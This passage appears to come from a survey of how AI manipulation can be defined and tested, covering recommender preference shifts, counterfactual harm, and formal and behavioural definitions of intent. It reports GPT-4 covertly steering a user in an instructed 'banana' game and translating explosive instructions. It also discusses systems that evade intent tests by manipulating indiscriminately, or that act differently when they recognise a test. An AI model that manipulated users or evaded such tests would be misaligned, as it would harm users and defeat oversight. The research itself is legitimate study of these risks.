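The method therefore makes people safer only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects the system has no incentive to cause rarely do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. But if the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise them, a recommender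 with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do so by predicting the reader's interests well. One such case shows that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

A rule against influence itself would cover these side effects. Such a rule can use the comparison with a system that does nothing, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues write out formally. Let θ₀, θ₁, … be the states of mind from which a person evaluates the system at successive steps. A policy π influences the person if

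P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the system does nothing).

A developer can require the two sides to be equal and maximise the person's satisfaction within that limit. When the researchers did this, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their toy examples. Almost anything useful a system tells someone affects how they think.

A system rewarded for keeping someone's views constant will still try to influence them, in order to prevent change. If a reader begins to change their mind after talking to a friend, the system gains by showing articles that change it back. In the river example, it might hold the person in place when they tried to walk away.

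### What experiments cannot identify

Computing a path-specific objective requires information that nobody can observe. Suppose a recommendation leads a listener to subscribe to a podcast, and the developer treats subscriptions as robust and tastes as delicate. The objective should count the extra listening that the subscription leads to directly, but not whatever the system gains because the subscription changes the listener's tastes over time. The developer therefore needs to know how much someone would listen if they had subscribed but their tastes had developed as though they had not. No experiment can create this combination, however many users take part.

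Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accordingly note that experiments cannot generally identify these effects beyond a single time step. A simulation can, because it can run the same user twice with the same random events and combine the results. For real users, the developer has to add assumptions or use an approximation. A poor approximation does not restore the incentive, as long as the value it supplies for Z is independent of the system's action, but it can make the system less useful. For example, a recommender trained as if tastes never changed will choose badly for people whose tastes change.

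The developer also has to draw the causal graph and observe the delicate state at least in part, which is hard for beliefs. Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a complicated ethical decision. Their own experiment involves such a decision, because it treats loyalty as robust. This lets the recommender keep all the reward it gets from loyal users, whether they return because the service is good or because they have formed a habit they regret. But treating all of a student's beliefs as delicate would leave the tutor with nothing to gain by teaching. A developer would have to separate beliefs about algebra, which the tutor may work on, from beliefs such as the student's opinion of the tutor.

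### Penalising the change instead

A developer worried about side effects can measure how much people change and subtract a penalty for that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in two stages in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

The first stage predicts how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule, the *choice model*, converts these estimates into a predicted choice. The network learns how preferences develop from the differences between predicted and actual choices. It can then simulate users of a new recommender.

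The second stage compares the predicted preferences with what the researchers call "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would have occurred if the user had seen a random selection of content, which they call the natural shift. The training objective then adds three terms:

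engagement judged by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement judged by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement judged by natural preferences

Engagement here measures how well the chosen item fits a given set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Content that fits a user's preferences only after the recommender has changed them scores low on the last two terms.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, who were more predictable, and therefore more profitable, when they had certain preferences. The table gives average totals per user, with all three terms weighted equally.

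| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards one narrow set of preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both baselines, and engagement fell by about 30%. The higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise exactly that sum.

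These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. A real developer would have to train on the network's predictions, so the researchers also tried that. The penalised long-horizon recommender then reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Overestimation is the dangerous error for a constraint, because a developer who rejected every recommender below a fixed threshold could approve a manipulative one.

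Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty responds to harmful side effects, but it does not remove the incentive to influence people. The recommendation can still affect the score through the user's preferences, because those preferences affect what the user chooses and therefore all three terms. The recommender can now gain by holding preferences near the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues recognise that relying on the initial-preference term alone would produce a system that actively keeps people as they are.

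### Changed compared with what?

All of these methods compare the person with some baseline, and choosing it involves a value judgement.

Measuring change from a person's starting point puts their earlier preferences ahead of their later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the problem with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, if a user named Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the best policy by this measure is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest.

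The same baseline can even reward a system for changing someone. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant does best by persuading him to become a poet and keeping him writing, even though he then rates every further step at −10.

Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system avoids trying to keep them the same, but it assumes those changes are acceptable, when people might have become radicalised on another platform. It also gives a system no credit for helping someone do better than they would have alone, as a tutor or therapist is supposed to. And it does not help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone.

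Nobody can observe this course directly, either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally know how a person's preferences would develop if that person could see and absorb all the available content. They use a random recommender instead because it at least has no strategy. In their simulation, random content still shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. A developer who adopts this baseline treats that shift as natural.

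For a language model, the baseline can be the model's own earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses why training on human preferences can make a model more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. Among the trained models in which this tendency has not increased, the paper finds the one closest to the result of unconstrained training, and derives a penalty on agreement that produces it. This method doesn't require predicting how users would have developed, but it permits as much flattery as the model showed before this training.

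### Harm as a baseline

A developer might decide that change is acceptable unless it leaves someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define this using causal models. Suppose the system takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed from the default action ā. U is the person's utility, as opposed to the system's score. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, and counts cases in which they would have been worse off as zero.

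Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80 patients in 100 survive under either treatment. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, and 10 of them would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

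Richens and colleagues make a system avoid harm by training it to maximise U − λh, where λ sets how strongly harm counts. In a statistical model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They found that lowering the dose could avoid 90% of the harm while giving up 2% of the benefit. They also prove that an objective based only on actual outcomes cannot reliably replace this one. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in the environment after which that objective favours a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains.

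Harm, like path-specific effects, is hard to measure because no patient is both treated and untreated. Outcome statistics give an upper limit on harm, equal to the smaller of the share of people who do well under the default and the share who do badly under the action. In the example, this limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so a trial could not show which one was killing people.

As a rule about influence, this definition permits the tutor, because the students end up better off than they would have been without lessons. It misses manipulation that leaves people no worse off, such as shaming someone into an exercise programme that does them good. It also requires a utility function for the person, and delicate states are by definition those for which such a function is hard to write. The definition is therefore easier to apply to a user's savings or health than to their politics. When a system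 changes what someone values, as with Bob, the developer also has to decide whether to judge harm by his old values or his new ones.

Choosing the default action involves judging what the system owes people. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and he has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him by keeping them. Similarly, a sales chatbot that doesn't mention a cheaper plan harms the customer only if its default is to mention it.

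In another of their examples, Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so under the basic formula Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues handle this with a path-specific version that ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, and under that version she did harm him. A company whose platform gets teenagers hooked could likewise argue that a rival would have hooked them anyway, and whether the platform counts as harmful depends on which version the developer uses. Richens and colleagues do not think one version is right for every case. If Alice shoots Bob painlessly to spare him death by torture, they use the basic formula, although the causal model can be the same as for a theft.

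*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their outcome to fall below that level. In one of the paper's cases, an automated system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes of using it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and they consider it a strength of their definition that it allows such disagreements. Training requires a single answer, so a developer who uses either definition has to settle these disputes in advance, for everyone the system will talk to.

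## Can a system's intent to influence someone be defined and tested?

The methods described so far assess a system by its training set-up or its effect on the person, neither of which explains why the trained system acts as it does. A chatbot that frightens a user into buying insurance may have done so to get the sale, or it may have repeated an alarming statistic that happened to have that effect. A definition of intent has to distinguish these two cases, preferably without assuming that software has or lacks a mind.

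Ward and colleagues base their definition on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy not to if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she intends to make them grow by watering them.

The same test distinguishes intended effects from side effects. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have set the fire if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. But he would still have set it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

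The means to a goal count as intended too. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because if any of these steps were certain to happen without it, the robot could skip that step. This matters for manipulation because changing someone's mind is usually a means to a click, a sale or a good rating.

### From the idea to a formal definition

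Three complications stand between this idea and a usable definition.

An agent can act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she would get only one of these. The definition therefore has to guarantee a set of outcomes together. But giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, and a set that included this fourth outcome would pass the test too. The set must therefore be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass.

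Chance can also produce the outcome an agent wants. For example, a spy might send false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into a minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that. A definition must therefore tie intent to particular *settings*, each of which is one combination of values for all the model's background variables.

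Finally, "another action" has to mean something specific. The definition compares the agent's policy π with a *reference set* of policies that it could have followed instead. With these pieces in place, the agent intentionally causes an outcome O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to some set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y comes with a set of settings in which it will be guaranteed, and e is one of the settings for O.
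2. For some reference policy π̂, E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y guaranteed].
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies condition 2.

The left side of condition 2 is the score the agent expects from its own policy, π. The right side is the score it would expect from the reference policy if the outcomes in Y, in their chosen settings, were the same as under π. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the agent preferred π in order to bring about those outcomes.

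The expectations are the agent's own, so intent depends on what it believes. In a much-discussed example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

### What the definition repairs, and what it leaves out

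The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which first defines intending to affect a variable in much the same way as above. To intend a particular value of that variable, the agent must also consider the value possible, and no other possible value can have a higher expected utility.

This second step gives odd results. Suppose viewers of the recommender from the opening section sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns it more than any choice of content could. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends people to "watch" by falling asleep, which it cannot influence, but not by getting hooked, which it can. The newer definition gives the opposite result in both cases. A sleeping viewer "watches" under any policy, so guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing, and the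 minimality condition excludes it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same under all its available policies.

They keep the minimality condition, however, which has a problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe. A student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to her, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying gives her 19. Without studying, she would get 20 if good grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow, but 10 if only the job were guaranteed. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the grades, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job. Similarly, a sales assistant rewarded both for a customer's trust and for the purchases it leads to could count as intending only the trust.

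Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. But this means that the modeller's choice of variables can change the verdict. In another of their cases, an agent diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The agent counts as intending the death if the model uses one variable for both the collision and the death, but not if it uses a separate variable for each. In the same way, a developer could clear a chatbot of intending to distress a user by using separate variables for "the user is alarmed" and "the user suffers".

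The law offers another standard. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, derives criteria for intent mainly from English and American criminal law. Ward and colleagues list seven of them and argue that their definition meets six:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
- The result need not be likely. An assassin who tries a very long shot and hits still intended to kill.
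- The agent's own beliefs decide what it foresaw.
- Intent does not depend on success.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- An agent intends a future result only if it is committed to the later actions that would bring it about.

The definition does not meet the criterion that an agent can *indirectly* intend side effects. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it may not want to kill the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die. English law calls this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. The formal definition treats the passengers' deaths as an unintended side effect.

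This gap matters for systems that influence people. The news app that makes its readers anxious without gaining from it does not directly intend their anxiety. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, since a court would not have to work out what the system was aiming at. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), suggests how definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's could include it.

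### The recommender, compared with what?

In the recommender example, the helpful policy and the addictive policy both score 1. Does either intend the viewer to watch?

If the reference policy is "always comedy", it scores 0.5 because drama viewers don't watch. If drama viewers were guaranteed to watch, it would score 1, the same as the helpful policy. Guaranteeing that comedy viewers watch would add nothing, since they already do. The helpful policy therefore intends drama viewers to watch. The same calculation applies to the addictive policy, which also gets every viewer to watch.

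When the two policies are compared with each other, each scores 1 before any outcome is guaranteed, so the smallest sufficient set of outcomes is empty. Neither policy therefore counts as intending any outcome relative to the other.

Intent to make someone watch therefore does not distinguish service from manipulation, because either both policies have that intent or neither does, depending on the reference policy. The tutor also intends to change what students believe.

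A more detailed model can do better by including a node for craving, which addictive content causes and which is enough to make anyone watch. When the reference policy is "always comedy", guaranteeing a craving in drama viewers would raise the reference score to 1, so the addictive policy intends that craving. The helpful policy does not intend a craving because it causes none.

| Policy | Reference policy | Intends viewers to watch? | Intends craving? |
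|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Always comedy | Yes, drama viewers | No |
| Addictive | Always comedy | Yes, drama viewers | Yes, in drama viewers |
| Helpful | Addictive | No | No |
| Addictive | Helpful | No | No |

Even here, the addictive policy counts as intending the craving in only half the people affected. It also creates a craving in comedy viewers, but theirs counts as a side effect because "always comedy" would have kept them watching anyway. If the recommender could also show nothing, and that were the reference, the addictive policy would count as intending the craving in everyone.

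In a similar example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

They suggest that the reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. He intends only to save a life when his choice is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to protect his shoes when it is compared with saving two.

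Applied to the recommender, this suggests using the helpful policy as the reference. When the two policies tie, the comparison is uninformative. But suppose a viewer with a craving watches for longer, which adds 0.2 to the score, so that the addictive policy earns 1.2 and the helpful one earns 1. Guaranteeing that viewers watch would not close this gap, because they watch under both policies. Guaranteeing a craving in every viewer would close it, by raising the helpful policy's score to 1.2. Relative to the helpful policy, then, the recommender intends the craving but not the watching, which is the verdict a developer would want. To reach that verdict, however, the developer must already know which policy counts as honest service and must have included craving in the model.

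### Intent and incentives in the same diagram

A diagram alone can be enough to rule out intent. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if there is a directed path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive. Without such a path, guaranteeing the outcome cannot change the utility, so the minimality condition excludes it. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities produces intent.

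The exact definitions differ, however, because the incentive must be present under every optimal policy, whereas intent belongs to the policy the system actually follows. A recommender that has learned the addictive policy intends craving, relative to "always comedy", even though it has no control incentive on craving by the exact definition. An intent test can therefore detect a manipulative policy in a set-up that passed the exact incentive test.

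### Inferring intent from behaviour

Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs. Courts have to infer these from what a defendant said and did. Ashton notes that people can inspect an algorithm directly, but that many learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. A language model's beliefs about the world, if it has any, are spread across billions of parameters.

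Ward and colleagues therefore add a definition that uses only behaviour. It is based on the policy that the system would adopt under each possible intervention on the environment. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, alone or as part of a minimal set of outcomes, would make the system adopt a different policy. An observer needs to know how the environment works and how the system responds to changes in it, but not what the system is trying to achieve.

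They prove that this behavioural intention coincides with the earlier, subjective kind under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility. It must also depart from the reference policy only when doing so gives it strictly higher expected utility.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing an outcome the current policy already produces does not change that policy's score. Suppose the system switches to another policy once the outcome is guaranteed. If it had no subjective intention to cause the outcome, the new policy would score lower than the old one, and a robustly optimal system would not have switched. Conversely, suppose the system does have the subjective intention. Then, once the outcome is guaranteed, the reference policy scores at least as well as the current one. The system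 switches because it is optimal if the reference policy scores better, and because of the second assumption if the two tie.

The recommender example shows how much the test depends on the second assumption. If everyone were guaranteed to watch, every policy would score 1. A recommender that satisfied the assumption would then go back to showing comedy, which would reveal its intent. A real recommender would not need to switch, because showing addictive content takes no extra effort, so it would continue and appear to have no such intent. Chatbots are often in this position, because flattering a user who was going to give five stars anyway takes no extra effort.

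The behavioural definition also applies to systems that few people would say have intentions. A thermostat switches off the heating when something else warms the room, so by this definition it intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They consider it more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

### The CoinRun agents and GPT-4

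The paper tries the behavioural test on two kinds of system. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Earlier researchers, including Lauro Langosco and colleagues, had trained agents on it. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end still ran to the end when the researchers moved the coin, even when it was directly in front of them, while agents trained with the coin in many places ran to the coin.

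Ward and colleagues treat these results as a test of intent. Guaranteeing the coin changed what the second agents did but not what the first agents did, so by this test only the second agents intended to get it. The result for the first agents also shows that a system need not intend the outcome its training rewarded. A model rewarded for engagement could likewise have learned habits that produce engagement, and keep them even when engagement doesn't depend on them.

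A strict test would have to examine every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible because a model with only 20 variables has more than a million possible sets. The experiment therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally intractable but manageable if one can assume that only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

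Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model, for intent by adding a sentence to the prompt that "guaranteed" an outcome and checking whether the reply changed meaningfully. They argue that GPT-4 adapts to new situations well enough for the theorem to apply approximately.

In the first demonstration, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

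The second demonstration is closer to manipulation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. When the user mentioned a banana first, it agreed, but when the user suggested an apple instead, it kept hinting. It had therefore intended to get the user to say "banana", not just any fruit. In a variation, the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

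In the third demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4's behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case the teaching was unintentional, because GPT-4 lacked the relevant knowledge, like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the purpose from the start, and the explicit mention of C-4 led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The teaching may then have been intentional. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the behaviour fits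 both.

The problem affects any intent test that works through the prompt. In the formal model, an intervention changes one outcome and leaves the agent's goals unchanged, but a sentence in a prompt can at once guarantee an outcome, reveal a fact and change what the model treats as its task. A third version of the request, in which the user mentions C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, would have helped. If GPT-4 had refused that too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, and the original translation would no longer be evidence of intent.

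Each demonstration is also a single exchange, and the researchers assumed that a reply with a different meaning reflected a different policy. Language models often vary their replies to the same prompt, so a test would need to show that the change in meaning is larger than this variation.

### Later tests of goals and intent

More recent work addresses some of these problems, though it mostly tests for goals or intent in general rather than intent to influence a person. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) examines whether language-model agents behave in undesirable ways that would help them reach their goals. Such behaviour does not show that the model chose it for its usefulness, since the model may have misunderstood an instruction or picked up an association in training. Unlike the C-4 test, the study controls for this by using matched versions of each task that vary one factor at a time, such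 as whether the behaviour is useful, whether the model has permission and whether an honest route is available.

The same paper addresses two other confounds. Models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so the researchers make the tasks resemble ordinary work and record any sign that a model has recognised the test. They also avoid asking models to play a character, because a model that behaves badly might then only be following the role. The banana game has a similar weakness, because GPT-4 was explicitly instructed to influence the user. The result shows that the test can detect an intention that the researchers supplied, but it is weaker evidence that the test would detect one that nobody asked for.

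A system may also fail to adapt because it lacks the ability, rather than the intent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, and combines behavioural tests with attempts to read an agent's internal representations. The agent it studied coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. A tester who inferred intent from every change in behaviour could mistake the effect of such cues for intent.

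Tests can also allow for uncertainty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a method that computes two scores from a record of what a system did. The *intention quotient* measures how intentional the behaviour looks, and the other score measures how much agency the system had. If agency is too low, or the intention quotient falls between a lower and an upper threshold, the evidence is judged insufficient. The method then generates a fixed number of similar scenarios and averages the scores over them. The result may still be inconclusive, which seems right for the C-4 translation.

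Using behavioural intention as a training penalty creates a different danger. The test detects systems that stop manipulating once the outcome is certain, so a system could pass by continuing to flatter or frighten every user, whether or not it needed to. The penalty would then favour indiscriminate manipulation over selective manipulation. Ashton raises a similar possibility for tests based on beliefs, where an algorithm might avoid a finding of intent by misjudging how likely its actions are to do harm.

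### Does manipulation require intent?

The main reason to require intent is to exclude accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider a system that is trying out actions at random during training and happens to do something covert and harmful that would earn it reward. This would count as manipulation under a definition based on incentives, covertness and harm. They think such a definition is too lax, because the behaviour is not part of a consistent pattern. Requiring intent would also exclude the case of the chatbot that happened to repeat an alarming statistic. Definitions of deception usually require intent for similar reasons.

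However, Carroll, Chan and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, or on how much of it should count. They suggest testing for planning by changing how a system's actions affect a person. If the system adapts to keep its influence, its behaviour looks planned. GPT-4 did this when the user said "apple". But a system that reliably manipulates people out of habit would not show such planning, and the lack of planning would not make its users any better off.

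Some manipulation may occur without anyone having the relevant intent. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of a fully automated A/B test, which shows two versions of a website to random visitors and adopts whichever sells more. The designer only wants a good website, but the test may select a design that exploits visitors' weaknesses, and many people would call the result manipulative.

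Recklessness offers a middle position. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, if they are intent on some aim and reckless about how they achieve it. This description fits systems trained on engagement or ratings.

In law, recklessness usually means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Ashton notes that recklessness should be easier than intent for a court to establish, but harder for a programmer to prevent. A rule against it needs an outside standard for which risks are unreasonable. That standard depends on severity, since a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Scale also matters, because a chatbot with a 0.1% chance of seriously misleading someone in each conversation has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent conversations. A system that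 represents no risks cannot consciously disregard one, so it may be necessary to judge the developer instead.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues try to keep intent in the definition of manipulation without making claims about a system's mind. In their abstract, they call a system manipulative if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly, though their main text does not settle on a definition. Ward and colleagues object that it is unclear what "as if" means here. Without that explanation, a tester would not know what behaviour to look for.

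Under a behavioural definition of intention, a system acts as if it were pursuing a change in someone when it would act differently if that change were guaranteed. By this definition, GPT-4 pursued a change in its user in the banana game. It arguably did so covertly, since a user who had not seen the instructions would not have known the purpose of the hints. Whether the verdict of manipulation is a false alarm depends on how much the user must be unaware of for influence to count as covert.

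## Can hidden influence and the bypassing of reason be made precise?

Whether GPT-4's hints in the banana game were covert depends on what has to stay hidden. Definitions based on reason raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide which ways of changing a person's mind bypass their reasoning.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as hidden if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Manipulation usually works by exploiting a weakness, but only its being hidden is essential. Someone who notices an attempt to influence them can weigh it, discount it or resist it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to an influence they do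 not notice.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. In the banana game, only the intended outcome was clearly hidden. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, any influence from AI-written text that wasn't labelled as such would count as manipulation, even if the text were an accurate storm warning.

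If an influence counts as hidden whenever people don't understand how it works, the definition wrongly classes some influences as manipulation. Few smokers could explain why a warning photograph of a diseased lung affects them more than a statistic does. Defenders of the account reply that smokers need only a rough understanding, and they can see that health officials put the picture there to frighten people off cigarettes. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead.

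The definition also seems to miss open manipulation. When a parent says "after all I've done for you", the child usually knows that this is a guilt trip and what the parent wants. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may recognise the tactic and still respond to it. Another example is a website that makes cancelling a subscription slow and tiring. Cardiff University cites a study of such designs whose title quotes a user: "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it."

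Defenders reply that open pressure is not manipulation. If the child cannot resist the guilt trip, the parent has coerced them. If the child can resist but gives in, they have made their own decision for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but a developer who accepts it still needs another rule to forbid guilt trips and obstructive cancellation pages.

Another reply is that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk also objects on moral grounds to any definition that requires hiddenness. If manipulation stops being manipulation once it is exposed, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims.

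Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's lack of understanding of a system as a proxy, but they note that many AI systems may already count as covert by this standard because so few people understand how they work. The helpful recommender and the addictive one would therefore get the same score.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the effect on the person instead. He compares manipulation to adjusting someone's psychological levers, of which there are three, each with its own ideals:

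- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should match what the person believes they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move them further from these ideals than they already are. A manipulator can do this without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The reminder is true but irrelevant to the decision.

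Manipulation also doesn't require anything hidden. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves, not to change her beliefs about what he wants, which she already knows. An open guilt trip can work in the same way.

Noggle's account also handles trust in testimony and appeals to emotion, two kinds of innocent influence that trouble definitions based on bypassing reason. People accept most testimony at face value. Klenk argues that this bypasses conscious deliberation without being manipulation, as does relying on a sound rule of thumb. For Noggle, a patient who trusts a competent doctor gains a true belief and so has made no mistake. A graphic smoking warning is acceptable as long as the fear it causes fits the danger.

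All of this depends on a standard for what is relevant or appropriate. Noggle acknowledges that there is no procedure for finding one, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so Iago manipulates Othello because Iago knows that Othello's jealousy is unfounded. But a language model may have no standards of its own. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which a developer would have to write down.

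Pressure tactics are a further difficulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* counts them among the problem cases when it objects that Noggle's account does not identify a single set of norms that all manipulation undermines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies in his 2025 book that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. This fits a parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea, but not one who calmly decides that ending the nagging is worth buying the phone.

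### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation as influence that aims at an effect, where an aim to reveal reasons to the person does not explain the choice of method. Klenk first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether their target sees good reasons.

A doctor who explains a diagnosis so that the patient can understand it passes this test, even if the patient just takes the doctor's word. A guilt trip fails it, even when it is done openly. A smoking warning passes if officials chose the photograph because it shows what smoking does, but fails if they chose it only because it did best in a trial of twenty pictures.

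So the same words can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. He therefore doubts that a classifier could recognise manipulation from text alone.

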